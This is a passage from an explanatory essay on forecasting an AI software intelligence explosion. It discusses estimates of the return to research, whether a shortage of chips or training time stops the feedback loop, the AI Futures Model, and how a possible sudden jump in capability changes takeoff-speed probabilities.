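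An unforeseen advance can also arrive while the loop is running. Suppose the next doubling would have taken a month, but someone finds a method that makes software 8 times better, the equivalent of three doublings. If the method was pure luck and leaves later improvements as easy to find as before, there are now 8 times as many AI researchers working on the same problem, and the next doubling takes about four days. If the difficulty instead depends on how good the software already is, the loop continues as if it had gone through those three doublings, and the next one takes about three weeks with *r* at 1.2 or seven weeks with *r* at 0.8. The size of the advance therefore doesn't determine whether later progress is 8 times faster or slower than before; either could happen.

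### Estimates of the return to research

Before AI takes over their work, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of total human research. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
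| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these figures are above 1, but they are rough. The figure for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and the number of researchers in a field is a poor measure of how much research they do. The last figure comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

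Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates because efficiency figures miss many improvements that developers make after training, as well as entirely new abilities. Counting each of these might double *r*, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power, which a loop on fixed hardware wouldn't have. These adjustments are judgments, and any one of them is large enough to move the image recognition estimate across the threshold or well away from it. A range of 0.5 to 2 covers everything in the table of doublings, from 85 years to 3 months.

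*r* must eventually fall to zero, however high it starts, because there is a limit to what a given stock of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. They point out that people vary widely in ability, and that humans are probably the first species clever enough to do science. These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly *r* falls as AI approaches the limit.

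### Whether a shortage of chips stops the loop

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and on computing power for experiments, and that the computing power is fixed while the amount of thinking grows without limit. If the elasticity is close to zero, extra thinking adds almost nothing. At 0.5, research can never go more than twice as fast as before. The ceiling is 16 times as fast at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9, and there is no ceiling at 1 or above.

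Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Epoch adds that inputs in other parts of the economy often can't easily replace one another.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure the elasticity from data on AI companies. Its baseline model implies that computing power and thinking are strong substitutes, so the loop could keep accelerating. Its other model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the best models, and it gives an elasticity of about zero. The results differ because a company whose computing power has grown 100-fold can run no more full-size experiments than before if its largest models have also grown 100-fold. Whether it effectively has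 far more compute for research depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

A summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a less extreme version of the objection. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output and thinking for one-third, doubling the thinking produces only a third of a doubling in research. That divides the effective return by three and puts it below 1. One proposed experiment would test the assumption directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

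Eth and Davidson have several replies:

- Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.
- AI researchers could run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.
- With plenty of time to think, they could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments better and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.
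- They could concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better ways of prompting a finished model or combining several copies of it.

The first reply holds only if researchers don't need bigger experiments as their models improve. The second depends on how well small tests predict large ones. The best-documented large advances, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, were the kind that small tests miss or understate. The third seems stronger, since human researchers do waste experiments, but AI researchers could gain from cutting that waste only until it was gone. Together, the replies make a complete standstill unlikely, but they don't show that *r* stays above 1.

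Training time is a separate obstacle. If each generation of AI has to train for months before it can help build the next, more research can't make the loop run in days. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30× gain, for example, would let developers train in a third of the time and still have a 10× improvement left for a better model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about shortages of training data.

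*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can speed up research, which matters for judging the effect of a missing ingredient. AI can do more research with each chip, or it can take over tasks that only humans could do before. Davidson's formula illustrates the difference. If humans still have to do 10% of research tasks, even unlimited AI labor raises output by at most 1,000×. Cutting the human share to 1% raises that ceiling to 1,000,000×. Once output is near the ceiling, making AI 1,000 times more efficient can therefore add little, but an advance that lets AI take over more tasks can raise the ceiling even if its compute-equivalent gain is negligible. The paper doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training.

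### Scale dependence cuts both ways

If the largest past gains grew with compute, the past rate of progress is a misleading guide to a loop that runs on fixed hardware. Forethought illustrates this with an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, which put the total gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400×. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155×, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even that slower rate relies almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

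Since *r* is the growth of software divided by the growth of research, halving software growth halves *r*. If the same correction applied to image recognition, the estimate there would fall from 1.4 to about 0.7, and the loop would die out instead of speeding up.

But past rates are also a less reliable guide if gains depend on scale. In Forethought's example, a loop that starts when training runs use 10³² FLOP could draw on methods that didn't work at 10²⁷, and nobody can infer how good those methods are from the ones that worked at 10¹⁸. Someone who accepts the argument should lower their central estimate of *r* and be less sure of it.

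These two changes have opposite effects on the chance of an accelerating loop. If a forecaster starts with the range for image recognition, centered on 1.4, and assumes the logarithm of *r* follows a bell curve, the chance that *r* is above 1 is about 85%. Halving the central estimate to 0.7 cuts that chance to 14%. Also doubling the width of the curve raises it to 29%, and raises the chance that *r* is above 2, which would mean a very fast loop, from less than 0.1% to more than 5%. Nobody knows how much wider the curve should be, so scale dependence is a reason to think acceleration is less likely than the raw estimates suggest, but not to treat its chance as negligible.

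### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public model is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. It divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI becomes an Automated Coder, meaning it can do all of a company's coding. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and may improve to superintelligence.

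The model estimates how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the median inputs, and without extra chips or better coding, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8 in the formula above. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. *AI 2027* had assumed that each doubling would take about 70% as long as the last, but doublings shorten that quickly or faster in only 17% of simulations. Takeoff is faster in the full model because companies keep adding chips.

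Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, got a 26% chance that AI goes from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it does so within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% after considering what the model omits, mainly that AI could also speed up chip design and production.

The model has no separate term for a new paradigm of unknown size. It extrapolates METR's time horizons, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its creators, asks whether it should instead give new paradigms some chance each year of changing the slope. A footnote mentions another option, a "discontinuous phase shift" at an uncertain date, and notes that the chance that the shift has already happened would still rise fairly smoothly over time. At 5% a year, for example, the cumulative chance is 23% after five years and 40% after ten. A forecast averaged over many simulations can therefore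 be a smooth curve even if every simulation contains a jump, so a smooth published forecast isn't evidence that its authors expect gradual progress.

Kokotajlo thinks current AI may really be limited by not learning as it works and by needing far more data than people do. But he isn't sure AI has to overcome either limitation before it can automate research, and he expects paradigm shifts of this kind to follow soon after research is automated. The missing ingredient would then be a product of the fast loop, rather than its cause as in the qualitative-gap argument. Byrnes expects the ingredient to come first, and we can't tell which of them is right from a model that extrapolates from language models.

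The model's results also depend on some very uncertain inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 of them, compared with 8 in its own model. Changing one input, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later 2026 update added two ways of estimating that date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers. In a simple version of the second, Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2× and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every 5 months until the speed-up reaches 20×. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings,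 or 21 months.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The similarity is only a modest reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. The dates are also for when AI will automate coding, so their agreement doesn't test how fast AI will improve afterwards.

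The same update did make the estimated takeoff somewhat slower and very short takeoffs less likely. The earlier version had let better software take effect without a new training run, and the update corrected this. One of the forecasters then added limits by hand. In a quarter of simulations, going from Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything must take at least six months, to allow for delays nobody has thought of. Some simulations also have a maximum of two, five or ten years, to allow for faster chip production. These limits are reasonable, but they directly set the length of the shortest and longest takeoffs.

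### Which inputs come from measurements

The growth of training compute is fairly well measured, but estimates of how fast training efficiency grows range from 1.3× to 60× a year. Estimates of *r* combine these figures with rough counts of researchers. Whitfill and Wu's data support opposite conclusions about the effect of a chip shortage under two reasonable models. Takeoff models also need an estimate of how much of the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came from AI, which people still dispute.

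The rest is mostly judgment. Nobody has measured the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it, and Davidson says most quantities of this kind can't currently be measured directly. In his analysis, the gap and the compute needed for AGI affect takeoff speed more than any other inputs. The speed-up at which AI could replace every programmer is also a guess.

The link between software progress and AI ability is also uncertain, so we could correctly forecast how fast software will improve and still not know how much more AI could do as a result. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 4 times as fast and considerably more capable. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope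 calculation.

### How a possible jump changes the forecast

The size of an unforeseen advance is the input with the least evidence, and it mainly affects the chance of a very short takeoff. In the earlier example, the gap is 4 orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, so the crossing takes 4 years. If exactly one unforeseen advance arrives at the start, and its size follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 2× and a tail exponent of 1, the median advance is 4× and shortens the crossing to 3.4 years. With an exponent of 0.5, which gives a heavier tail, the median advance is 8× and the crossing takes 3.1 years.

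Takeoff can finish within a year only if the advance is worth at least 1,000×. The chance of an advance that large is 0.2% with the first exponent and 4.5% with the second. That is 22 times as high, although the median takeoff time differs by less than four months. The record of past advances is too short to tell the two exponents apart.

Davidson's simulations mostly exclude such cases, because they keep each input between a conservative and an aggressive value and always model progress as smooth. The table adds the possibility of a jump to his results, on the assumption that a jump would carry AI across the whole gap within weeks and that the spread he reported holds in all other cases.

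| Chance of such a jump | Median crossing | Crossing takes under a year | Crossing takes under 0.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 years | 15% | 1% |
| 2% | 2.8 years | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 23% | 11% |
| 30% | 1.6 years | 40% | 31% |

A 10% chance of a jump shortens the median crossing time by about five months but makes a crossing that takes less than 0.3 years eleven times as likely. The median falls substantially only when the jump becomes fairly probable.

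Davidson made a similar correction. He estimated about a 6% chance of a jump worth more than ten years of past progress somewhere around the human range. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a crossing in under a year, mostly because of possible jumps, and made other crossings about 30% longer to allow for delays in developing and using AI. With these changes, the fastest tenth of outcomes takes less than 0.3 years, down from 0.8, and the slowest tenth takes more than 20 years, up from 12.5. The median is still about 3 years.
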